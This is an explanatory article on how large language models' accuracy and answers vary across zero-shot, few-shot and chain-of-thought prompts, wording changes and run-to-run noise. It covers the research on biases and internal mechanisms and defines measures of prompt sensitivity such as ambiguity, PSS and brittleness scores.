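# Prompt-strategy sensitivity in large language models: how accuracy and answers change across zero-shot, one-shot and chain-of-thought prompts, and what that means for choosing a model

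## Prompting strategies and the three kinds of variation

A large language model is a computer program that continues a given text, called the prompt. It computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. A prompt can be just a question, but developers often add instructions, background documents, solved examples and rules about the form of the answer. Changing the prompt can take the same model from getting most of a test right to getting most of it wrong.

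A prompting strategy is the general way a prompt presents a task: directly, with examples, or with a request to reason first. The terms "zero-shot" and "one-shot" refer to the number of solved examples, or "shots", in the prompt.

### One question, five prompts

An item is one question in a test set, such as "A library has 40 books on its shelves, lends out 12 and buys 5. How many books does it have on its shelves now?" The correct answer is 33.

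| Strategy | Full text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A library has 40 books on its shelves. It lends out 12 and buys 5. How many are on the shelves now? |
| One-shot | A farmer has 6 hens. She sells 2 and buys 7. How many has she now? The answer is 11. A library has 40 books on its shelves. It lends out 12 and buys 5. How many are on the shelves now? |
| Few-shot | A farmer has 6 hens. She sells 2 and buys 7. How many has she now? The answer is 11. A bus carries 20 people. 8 get off and 3 get on. How many are aboard? The answer is 15. A library has 40 books on its shelves. It lends out 12 and buys 5. How many are on the shelves now? |
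| Few-shot chain-of-thought | A farmer has 6 hens. She sells 2 and buys 7. How many has she now? Selling 2 leaves 4, and 4 + 7 = 11. The answer is 11. A bus carries 20 people. 8 get off and 3 get on. How many are aboard? When 8 get off, 12 remain, and 12 + 3 = 15. The answer is 15. A library has 40 books on its shelves. It lends out 12 and buys 5. How many are on the shelves now? |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | A library has 40 books on its shelves. It lends out 12 and buys 5. How many are on the shelves now? Let's think step by step. |

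A chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt either asks for written reasoning before the answer, as in the last row, or demonstrates it, as in the row above that.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) popularised few-shot prompting when it introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Until then, adapting a model to a new task usually meant fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights (the numbers set by training) by training it further on thousands of examples. GPT-3's weights stayed the same, and the examples went in the prompt. There were typically 10 to 100 of them, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once. In the paper's translation example, which *The Prompt Report* (2024) reprints, the prompt contains the instruction "Translate English to French", optionally a solved pair such as "sea otter => loutre de mer", and then the word "cheese" followed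 by an arrow. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no example, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

Plain examples did much less for problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) therefore wrote out the working in each solved example. Eight such examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT model and Google's largest PaLM model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. Later that year, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples and appended the sentence "Let's think step by step". They tested all the strategies on one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, using MultiArith, another set of word problems. The model solved 17.7% of the problems when asked directly, 33.8% with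 eight plain examples, 78.7% with the added sentence, and 93.0% with eight examples that showed the working. On CommonsenseQA, however, where the questions need everyday knowledge more than calculation, the added sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

### Reasoning without being asked

Developers have since trained models, called reasoning models, to produce their own reasoning before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for it. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to train such a model. The training program drew 16 answers to each problem and rewarded those whose final result was correct, without prescribing how the model should reason. During this training, an early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and its answers grew much longer.

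The older strategies fit such models badly. Guo and colleagues found that few-shot prompts consistently lowered the finished model's performance, and they advise users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format. *Reasoning best practices*, OpenAI's guide to its o-series reasoning models, calls "think step by step" unnecessary and warns that it can sometimes hinder performance. It suggests trying a zero-shot prompt first and adding examples only where the output must meet complex requirements. For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI similarly advises stating the outcome and leaving out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters.

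In some current models, the prompt no longer determines whether the model reasons. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers cannot turn off thinking, the company's name for the reasoning text, and can only set an effort level that controls its depth. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change in OpenAI's models, from a few-shot text predictor to systems with adjustable reasoning effort, but still lists prompt sensitivity among the limitations that have persisted through every generation.

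Reasoning models change what a comparison of prompting strategies measures. With GPT-3, comparing zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompts showed the effect of adding written reasoning. A reasoning model reasons under both prompts, so the comparison shows only whether explicitly asking for reasoning makes a difference. A small gap between strategies on a reasoning model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the same gap would have been in 2022.

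### Strategy, wording and noise

People often use "prompt sensitivity" to mean any of three kinds of variation in a model's answers. Strategy sensitivity is how much accuracy or answers change when the prompting strategy changes, such as from the first row of the table to the last. Wording sensitivity is how much they change when the strategy and meaning stay fixed and only the phrasing, format or typos differ, as in "How many are on the shelves now?" and "What number of books remains on the shelves?" Run-to-run noise is how much answers differ between runs of exactly the same prompt.

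Adding an example to a prompt changes the strategy and also gives the model more information about the task. Brown and colleagues note that it can be hard to convey the content or format of a task without an example. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide includes a sample prompt for sorting product reviews. Its instruction asks for one of the labels Positive, Negative or Neutral but does not say how to label a mixed review. One of its examples, a review that calls the battery life okay and the ear pads cheap, is labelled Neutral, which shows that a mixed review can receive that label.

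Asking for reasoning adds computation because the model generates more text before it answers. Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra length alone explained their gains by having models output a row of dots, as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, before the answer. Accuracy was about the same as without any reasoning, so the content of the intermediate steps seems to matter as well as their length.

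We should therefore expect some change in accuracy between strategies, and a developer may well want it. Low strategy sensitivity is not good in itself, because a model that made no use of a helpful example would also look perfectly stable.

A change of wording can alter results a lot, even though the task is the same and the model has received no new information. Wei and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Zhao and colleagues for GPT-3 on SST-2, a test of whether a model can classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Reordering the same few examples in the prompt moved accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. This counts as wording sensitivity because the new order added no information about film reviews. The effect is not universal, since the chain-of-thought prompts that Wei and colleagues wrote for arithmetic held up well when they shuffled the examples.

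Changing a prompt's wording can also change its strategy. Adding "reply with the number only" to the library question, for example, prevents a model without built-in reasoning from working through the problem before it answers. Labels can also mislead, so it helps to read the prompt itself. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, compared zero-shot, CoT and few-shot CoT prompts, but on TruthfulQA, one of their four benchmarks, the CoT prompts kept a rule that the model output only the answer. They rightly caution against reading those results as a test of free reasoning.

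Run-to-run noise comes mostly from how a program selects each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. When a program selects tokens at random instead, a higher temperature setting makes it pick less probable tokens more often. Kojima and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so they treated their zero-shot results as deterministic, meaning that a second run would give the same answers.

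Users of commercial services cannot count on getting the same answer each time they send the same prompt. OpenAI describes its models' output as non-deterministic, and Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature from requests to Claude Fable 5.2. The variation is not always small. When Guo and colleagues replaced single answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a majority vote over repeated answers to the same AIME problems, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. A vote can only help if the repeated answers disagree, so the same prompt must have produced both right and wrong answers on a fair number of problems.

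Comparing one zero-shot prompt with one chain-of-thought prompt, each sent once per item, mixes all three kinds of variation. The difference in scores may come from the strategy, the wording of each prompt, or random variation between runs. Separating these causes takes several wordings of each strategy and several runs of each wording.

### From prompt to score

To measure accuracy on a benchmark, the evaluator fits each item into a prompt and the model generates text. A program then extracts an answer from that text and marks it right or wrong against the answer key. Accuracy is the average of these marks. Extraction can introduce errors. If the model writes "40 − 12 = 28, and 28 + 5 = 33", a program that takes the first number will record 40 instead of 33. Kojima and colleagues dealt with this by sending the reasoning back to the model with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer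 (arabic numerals) is", and taking the first number that followed. The choice of phrase also affected the results. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, switching to "The answer is" raised measured zero-shot accuracy from 12.7% to 54.3%. A difference in accuracy between two prompts can therefore come from the scoring as well as from the model.

### Three deployment situations

How much this variation matters to a deployer (a person or company that puts a model to use) depends on who writes the prompts and what stays fixed.

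Suppose a shop sorts its incoming reviews with the same prompt every time. Its developer can try each strategy on a few hundred reviews with known labels and keep the best one, however badly the others did. Strategy sensitivity is then mainly a reason to test models before choosing one. Manik and Wang found that changing the strategy reordered their seven open models, so a ranking made with someone else's prompt may not hold for the shop's. Wording sensitivity matters much less once the wording is fixed, but run-to-run noise remains, and the same review sent twice may get different labels.

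When many users write their own prompts, as with an assistant open to a company's whole staff, a model's accuracy across all those prompts, including the poor ones, matters much more than its best score. One person may ask the question directly, another may include an example, and a third may type in a hurry and misspell many words. Nobody selects the best prompt for them, so two employees with the same question may act on different answers. The developer still has some control. For example, OpenAI ranks a developer's message above the user's, so the developer can put a rule about the form of the answer there and have it apply to everyone.

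In the remaining situation, the developer replaces the model but keeps the prompt, and the answers can still change. OpenAI warns that even different snapshots (dated versions) within one model family can produce different results. It recommends pinning an application to one snapshot and keeping a set of tests to run before any upgrade. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for that model and can make its output worse. Instructions that tell the model to explain its internal reasoning in the reply can even trigger a refusal.

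According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 usually follows an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating", but in the company's tests the same instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Because thinking counts towards the developer's limit on output length, an application that relied on the instruction to stay within a tight limit can use up the limit on reasoning and return no answer text. Anthropic advises developers to remove such instructions, lower the effort level or raise the limit, and to recheck every instruction carried over from the old model.

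## Why a change of prompt changes the answer

A model computes the probabilities of the next token from the whole prompt, so even an extra space can shift them a little. The answer changes only if the shift makes a different token the most probable. If a model gives "Positive" a probability of 95% for some review, it takes a large shift to change the label, but at 52% a new line break may be enough. The same edit can therefore change a few answers in a test set and leave most the same.

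### Examples show the labels and also skew them

Solved examples show a model what kind of answer the prompt calls for. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) demonstrates this with yes-or-no questions on politics. The models spread their probability over many tokens when given no examples, but put most of it on "yes" and "no" when given some. Randomised examples had a similar effect, but the content still mattered, since genuine examples could substantially change the measured political leaning.

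Worked examples in mathematics seem to affect recent models in much the same way. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) blanked out more and more of the worked examples in GSM8K prompts, and accuracy fell at each stage. Keeping only the closing words "So the answer is" still helped, but blanking those too brought accuracy back to its level without examples. The examples helped mostly by showing the model how to format its answer, since the marking program often misread answers to prompts without examples. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the program, ordinary worked examples rarely helped models such as the Qwen2.5 series. Some older or very small models, including Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, still solved more problems with examples, probably because they could not produce the intermediate steps unaided.

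Examples also push a model towards particular labels. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) traced GPT-3's instability, including changes in accuracy when the examples are reordered, to three biases. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the examples (majority-label bias), labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias) and words common in its training text (common-token bias).

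Majority-label bias explains how one example can be worse than none. A single example puts only one label in the prompt, and GPT-3 often repeated it. On DBPedia, a test with 14 topics, the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 model in the study fell from 36.0% with no example to 25.9% with one. Recency bias can outweigh majority-label bias. After three positive film reviews and then a negative one, the same model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. GPT-3 was also biased towards common words. It predicted the DBPedia label "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test contains equal numbers of each topic.

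Recency alone can flip a label, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Positive is 1.5 times as likely as Negative for the review "It does the job", and a label's odds double when it appears last in the prompt. If the last label is Negative, Negative becomes the more likely answer.

| Order of the two examples | Odds, Positive to Negative | Probability of Positive | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
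| Positive, then negative | 1.5 to 2 | 43% | Negative |
| Negative, then positive | 3 to 1 | 75% | Positive |

Zhao and colleagues found this effect with a real pair of examples, a complaint about a Disney sequel and praise for an independent film. When the complaint came first, the smallest GPT-3 model classified 88.5% of test reviews correctly. Reversing the order reduced its accuracy to 51.3%, close to chance.

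Only the order changed, so the order must have caused the drop. To isolate the bias, Zhao and colleagues replaced the test review with "N/A", which should score 50% Positive. After two balanced examples, GPT-3 gave it 61.8%. With another prompt, the model would have been 94% accurate if the probability required to answer Positive had been 68% instead of 50%. So the model had ranked the reviews well, and the prompt had mainly shifted the cutoff that best separated positive reviews from negative ones. Calibration, which a later section covers, corrects this shift.

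*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two biases that were later added to the list. In domain-label bias, words typical of the subject pull the model towards a label. The other bias is linked to how many tokens a label has.

Majority-label bias persists in newer models, but it may be stronger towards one label than the other. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge to accept or reject 200 fixed answers to questions about videos. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge, whose prompt contained four examples, accepted 58.0% when one example was an acceptance, about 55% when two were, and 86.0% when three were. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge was already biased towards acceptance, so examples of acceptance added to this bias while examples of rejection only offset it. However,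 the set of examples with three acceptances also had a different mix of question types, which weakens the evidence. Runs with a single example partly avoid this problem and show a smaller effect in the same direction.

Examples can lower a reasoning model's accuracy because the model follows them too closely. DeepSeek's developers had reported that few-shot prompts make such models less accurate, and Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *From Harm to Help*. For each test problem they supplied closely related problems with full solutions, and accuracy fell in all five models they tested. They found that the models copied steps from problems that only looked similar, or failed to adapt the method. One problem asked for seating plans in which nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The example dealt with adjacent pairs, and the model wrongly ruled out any two people sitting together.

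These diagnoses come from reading individual answers. Wang and colleagues also ran a test in which the model reasoned with the example in view, but they removed the example before the model wrote its final answer. Accuracy was higher than with the ordinary one-shot prompt but lower than with the prompt without examples. Some of the harm therefore occurs when the model writes its answer, after it has finished reasoning.

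### Written reasoning adds computation and more places to go wrong

A model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates the hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. If the prompt asks for the answer alone, the model has to compute the result before it writes the first token after the question. If the model writes out its reasoning first, each new token brings another pass through the stack, and the model can use the results it has already written. In the library question, once the model has written "40 − 12 = 28", it only has to compute 28 + 5.

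Longer reasoning also creates more chances for error. If each step is right 98% of the time and no step corrects an earlier mistake, a five-step solution is correct about 90% of the time and a twenty-step solution about 67%. Long reasoning may also reach the output limit before the model gives an answer, and a marking program will usually count a missing answer as wrong.

Reasoning can also make answers less stable. In *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023) changed parts of each test input and counted how many predictions differed from the most common one. Averaged over three models, switching from a plain instruction to a chain-of-thought prompt raised accuracy from 71.1% to 72.9%, but it also raised the share of differing predictions from 22.6% to 27.0%. These were mostly language tasks, which benefit less from reasoning than arithmetic does.

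Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain comes from the extra computation and how much from what the steps contain. Wei and colleagues' test with a row of dots suggested that length alone does little. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) had 25 newer models answer the same questions many times, then paired short solutions with ones that followed the same plan but were at least 1.5 times as long. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the longer solutions from 13 independently trained reasoning models were right 0.5 percentage points less often, which is practically no difference.

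On MATH-500, longer solutions did 1.9 points better than shorter ones in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Longer solutions also did better on the easier GSM8K in some models without built-in reasoning. In the DeepSeek models, the extra text in a longer solution was more likely to include checks of the result when that solution beat the shorter one, but no more likely to include restatement or elaboration. The comparison was carefully matched, but this is still a correlation, and an attempt that is already going well may be easier to check.

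To get causal evidence, Wang and Reid gave models ready-made solutions and changed the text. When they padded a short solution to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant sentences, accuracy stayed close to that of the short version. Genuine reasoning of about 139 words produced accuracy 2 to 25 points higher than the padded version in all six models. In a related arithmetic test, they masked every number in the solutions, and the advantage of full wording over terse wording roughly tripled, so the models cannot merely have been copying figures from the longer text. On StrategyQA, however, fuller reasoning lowered accuracy in two of four model families. The sizes of these effects may also differ in ordinary use, where a model continues its own text instead of reading a supplied solution.

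A chain-of-thought prompt should therefore help most when it leads a model to write useful steps or checks that it would otherwise leave out.

### Prompts that never state the task

Part of the sensitivity reported in the older literature comes from prompts that don't clearly state the task. A prompt in the style of the GPT-3 paper might consist of a film review followed by "Sentiment:". It doesn't specify that the answer must be "positive" or "negative", so a model may well continue by describing the film.

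Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared ten minimal prompts of this kind with ten that stated the task and listed the possible labels. They tested three Llama models, each in a base version, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which was further trained to follow requests. The tasks were classifying film reviews (SST-2), classifying news by topic (AG News) and answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU).

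The table shows some results for the base models. A program chose each answer by comparing only the probabilities of the label words. Each cell gives the mean accuracy over ten prompts, with the standard deviation, which measures how much accuracy varied between prompts, in brackets.

| Base model and task | Minimal prompts | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
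| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, film reviews | 82.6% (5.1) | 77.6% (11.9) |
| Llama-2-13B, news topics | 60.5% (7.6) | 49.4% (3.8) |

Full instructions helped Llama-3.1-8B a great deal and almost removed the spread between prompts on the multiple-choice questions. But they lowered accuracy in other cases, including for all three base models on news topics, so adding instructions is not a reliable fix on its own.

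Low probabilities for the label words help explain why minimal prompts are fragile. For Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, "negative" and "positive" together received about 2.5% of the probability under minimal prompts and about 53% under full instructions. With a minimal prompt, the label depends on which of two small probabilities is larger, and a trivial edit can change that. Pecher and colleagues also found that prompts that gave the labels more probability tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.76, 0.53 and 0.34 for the three models. However, Llama-3.2-3B reached 82.6% accuracy on film reviews with less than 1% of the probability on the two labels.

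A model may have the information it needs and still fail to output the right label. To test this, Pecher and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right label from the hidden state at one layer. In the two Llama-3 models, probes on the middle layers did well even under minimal prompts, but their accuracy fell in the last layers. The failure therefore seems to occur mostly late, as the model turns its hidden state into a next token. However, a probe can show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to answer.

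Many well-known findings on prompt sensitivity, including those of Zhao and colleagues, come from minimal prompts, so they probably overstate how much results would vary for a developer who writes out the task in full for a current model. Results on Llama-3.1-8B still had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across the ten full instructions for film reviews. Pecher and colleagues also cite other studies that found large effects with well-specified prompts, though often after bigger changes of wording.

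Examples could make up for missing instructions. When Pecher and colleagues added two examples per label to minimal prompts, Llama-2-13B's score on news topics rose from 60.5% to 76.8%, and the standard deviation fell from 7.6 to 1.3 points. Zhao and colleagues found that examples are themselves a source of instability, but they changed the examples and their order, whereas Pecher and colleagues changed the wording around a balanced set of examples. Adding examples can make the surrounding wording matter less while making the results depend on which examples the developer picked.

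### Following a rewording through the layers

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derive a limit on how far a rewording can move the probability of an answer. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Take two prompts with the same meaning and record their hidden states at some layer, h₀ and h₁. The difference between them is Δh = h₁ − h₀.
2. Compute the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the logarithm of the answer's probability p changes as each number in h₀ changes. For a small difference, the total change is roughly g · Δh: multiply each entry of g by the matching entry of Δh and add up the results. This is a first-order Taylor expansion.
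3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a sum can never exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. This gives, approximately, |Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖.

Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers and g were (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. A difference of (3, 4) has length 5, so the limit is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The change is 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, equal to the limit. A difference of (4, −3) has the same length, but the change is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. A large distance between two prompts therefore allows a large change in the answer but doesn't guarantee one.

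Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates for the same multiple-choice questions. The gradient generally shrank from the early layers to the late ones, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew enough to raise the limit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance grew from near 0 to about 70. The formula is less reliable at such a large distance, because the approximation in the second step holds only for small differences.

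In most cases, typing errors moved the hidden state further than stray spaces or changed capitals did, and replacing words with synonyms moved it least. A misspelt word splits into different tokens, whereas a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. Within each model family, models with a higher limit tended to score worse on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. This is only a correlation, based on just two or three models per family.

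To test for a cause, Liu and Chu changed the hidden state directly, using a form of activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the technique with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". A researcher copies internal values from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run at one layer. If the output then shifts towards "Paris", the copied values were enough to cause that shift.

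Liu and Chu replaced the model's hidden state for one wording of a prompt with its hidden state for another, then let the model finish. Before the copying, the log probability of the correct answer in Qwen1.5-4B differed between two wordings by an average of 2.49, a factor of about 12 in probability. Copying the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, and copying it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about 2. All 11 models showed the same pattern.

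This is causal evidence that rewording a prompt affects the answer through the hidden state. But part of the result follows from the method, because copying the hidden state at a later layer leaves fewer layers in which the two runs can diverge. The result also doesn't explain why training leaves equivalent prompts with such different hidden states. One possible reason is that a text's style helps predict its next word, so training on next-word prediction favors preserving differences in wording.

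*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses patching to study a change of strategy. It copied internal values from runs with written reasoning into runs without it, on 32 arithmetic word problems, and used random values as a control. The paper concludes that disturbance alone does not explain the effect and that the copied values carry something specific to reasoning. The result is only suggestive, because each problem is worth about 3 percentage points. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions more generally that patching results can change with the choice of prompts and measure, and that they show that a component contributes under one set-up without explaining the model's whole procedure.

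Other explanations based on model internals rely on correlations. Lu and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each token mattered to the output. Tokens in the instruction and other fixed parts of the prompt mattered more than tokens in the test input, and the larger that gap was, the less the predictions changed when the input changed (a correlation of −0.76).

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measure interactions between words. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. They mask words and record the model's score for the right answer. The interaction of two words is the score with both visible, minus the score with only the first, minus the score with only the second, plus the score with neither. With invented scores of 1.0, −1.5,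 −1.8 and −2.0, that gives 1.0 + 1.5 + 1.8 − 2.0 = 2.3, a strong joint effect. Larger groups of words follow the same pattern of adding and subtracting.

The model's score is exactly the sum of all the interactions. This would be true of any function, so it does not show that the model works by combining words in this way. A more informative result is that only about 3% to 5% of the interactions were enough to nearly reproduce the score in the models Qin and colleagues checked.

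In one multiple-choice question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched a model from the right option to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across many questions, most of the important interactions changed sign or changed in size by at least a factor of two, even when the answer stayed the same. Unstable interactions therefore don't always change the answer, because their effects can cancel out. Qin and colleagues did not alter the interactions directly to see whether the answer changed, so their evidence is only correlational.

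Qin and colleagues then compared 50 open models on this measure. Instruction-tuned models were generally more stable than base models, and larger models were generally more stable than smaller ones from the same family. Adding examples to the prompt also made the interactions more stable, and for most models the first example brought the largest improvement. This agrees with Pecher and colleagues' result and has the same limit. Qin and colleagues varied the format and wording around the examples, so their measure does not capture the instability that Zhao and colleagues produced by reordering the examples.

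## How the variation is measured

To measure prompt sensitivity, an evaluator fills in a grid. Each row is an item, each column is a prompt, and each cell holds a 1 if the model answered that item correctly with that prompt and a 0 if it didn't. A column's average is the model's accuracy with that prompt. Some measures compare only these averages, while others compare the cells within each row.

The choice matters a great deal, as this invented example shows. Models A and B each answer ten yes-or-no questions under three strategies. Each cell below lists the marks for zero-shot, one-shot and chain-of-thought, in that order.

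| Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 4 to 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 8 to 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

Both models answer 7 of 10 items correctly under every strategy. Model A fails items 8 to 10 each time, while Model B fails a different three each time, so item 7 is the only one Model B gets right every time.

### Comparing accuracies

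The range is the best accuracy minus the worst across a stated set of prompts. If three prompts give 70%, 74% and 78%, the range is 8 percentage points. Adding a prompt can widen the range but never narrow it, so a range over three prompts isn't comparable with a range over twelve. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-70B-chat up to 11 phrasings of each query and recorded its best and worst scores on that query. The average gap grew from 16 points with two phrasings to 34 with five and 45 with eleven.

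The standard deviation uses every prompt and doesn't grow systematically with their number:

s = √[ Σ(aⱼ − ā)² ÷ (k − 1) ]

Here aⱼ is the accuracy with prompt j, ā is the mean accuracy and k is the number of prompts. For accuracies of 70%, 74% and 78%, the deviations from the mean are −4, 0 and 4, so s = √(32 ÷ 2) = 4 points.

Worst-prompt accuracy has two meanings. It can be the lowest column average, which is what a developer would get by using the worst tested prompt for every item. Cao and colleagues instead take the worst result for each item and average those results. With right-or-wrong marks, this stricter version is the share of items that a model gets right under every prompt, which is 70% for model A and 10% for model B. Like the range, it gets worse as the evaluator adds prompts.

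If the aim is to rank models, Spearman's rank correlation shows how far a new prompt changes the order. The evaluator ranks n models under each of two prompts and takes d, the difference between a model's two ranks. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Spearman's ρ is 1 when two prompts rank the models in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. If the top two of six models swap places and the rest stay put, the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94, which is high given that the best model has changed. The value would be the same whether those two models were 0.1 or 10 points apart. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found in *State of What Art?* that just rephrasing an instruction could drastically change models' scores and relative standing.

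### Steady accuracy can hide changing answers

The range and standard deviation are 0 for both models in the example, although model B's results change on nine items out of ten. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) calls this pattern prompt multiplicity and measures it with ambiguity, the share of items for which at least two prompts lead to different answers. Ambiguity is 0% for model A and 90% for model B.

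A model's accuracy can stay nearly constant while many of its answers change. Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the order of the answer options on Med-HALT, a medical multiple-choice test. Llama-2-13B-Chat averaged 34.8% accuracy and Llama-3-8B-Instruct 34.6%, both with a standard deviation below half a percentage point. But Llama-2-13B-Chat changed its answer to 60.5% of the questions, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 31.0%.

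*On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation*, a 2025 version of the study, describes more than half of responses as changing between correct and incorrect on benchmarks such as Med-HALT. The 2026 paper's definition of ambiguity also includes switches from one wrong option to another. Such switches are probably common when accuracy is near 35%, so the share of items that changed correctness may well be lower than 60.5%.

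An answer that never changes can still be wrong. One Med-HALT question concerns a pregnant woman whose doctors are testing her for Lyme disease. The base version of Llama-3-8B gave different answers when the order of the options changed. The Instruct version always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. Rephrasing the question would reveal the base version's inconsistency but not the Instruct version's repeated error.

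Ambiguity also depends on how many prompts the evaluator tries. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared answers to a question and up to five paraphrases of it, and the number of distinct answers kept rising as paraphrases were added. Ganesh and colleagues' other measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer to an item, so it doesn't depend on the number of prompts.

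### Scoring each item across prompts

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, apply a similar idea to correctness. For each item they take every pair of prompts, find the absolute difference between the two marks, and average those differences. The PromptSensiScore (PSS) is the mean over all items:

PSS = (1/N) × Σᵢ [ Σ |Y(p) − Y(p′)| ÷ number of prompt pairs ]

For items with a right answer, Y is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For other items, Y is a quality score between 0 and 1. Model B's marks for item 1 are 1, 0 and 1, so two of the three pairs differ and the item's score is 2/3. Nine such items and one whose marks don't change average to a PSS of 0.60. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a model with a score below 0.1 as highly robust, but say some tasks, such as coding assistance, may require greater robustness.

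Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, divide the variance of the whole grid into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance of the items' average marks, which is large when some items are always easy and others always hard. V_prompt is the variance among the marks for a single item, averaged over items. For marks of 1 and 0 with mean p, the variance is p(1 − p), so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both models.

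Model A's marks never vary within an item, so V_prompt is 0 and V_item is the full 0.21. For model B, nine items each have an average mark of 2/3 and a variance of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. V_prompt is therefore 9 × 2/9 ÷ 10 = 0.20, which leaves 0.01 for V_item.

When answers are marked right or wrong and each item has k prompts, the PSS always equals V_prompt multiplied by 2k/(k − 1), so the two measures contain the same information. The multiplier here is 3. Romanou and colleagues divide V_prompt by the total variance and call the result the brittleness score, which is 0 for model A and 95% for model B.

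This division can mislead for very accurate models. Suppose a model always gets 98 of 100 items right and gets the other two right with half of the prompts. V_prompt is only 0.005, but the total variance is 0.0099, so the brittleness score is 51%. Reporting V_prompt or the number of items that changed next to the score helps.

### Measures that need no correct answers

A company with thousands of unlabelled customer messages can't compute accuracy, but it can still check whether the labels change. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, define sensitivity for this purpose. For an item x, let p(c) be the share of prompts that lead to label c, or the average probability of that label if the model provides probabilities. With C possible labels,

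S(x) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c) ÷ ln C

Normalised entropy measures how much an item's label varies across prompts. It is 0 if every prompt leads to the same label and 1 if the prompts are spread evenly over all the possible labels. Nine of model B's ten items are unstable, and each of those scores 0.92, so the average over all ten is 0.83.

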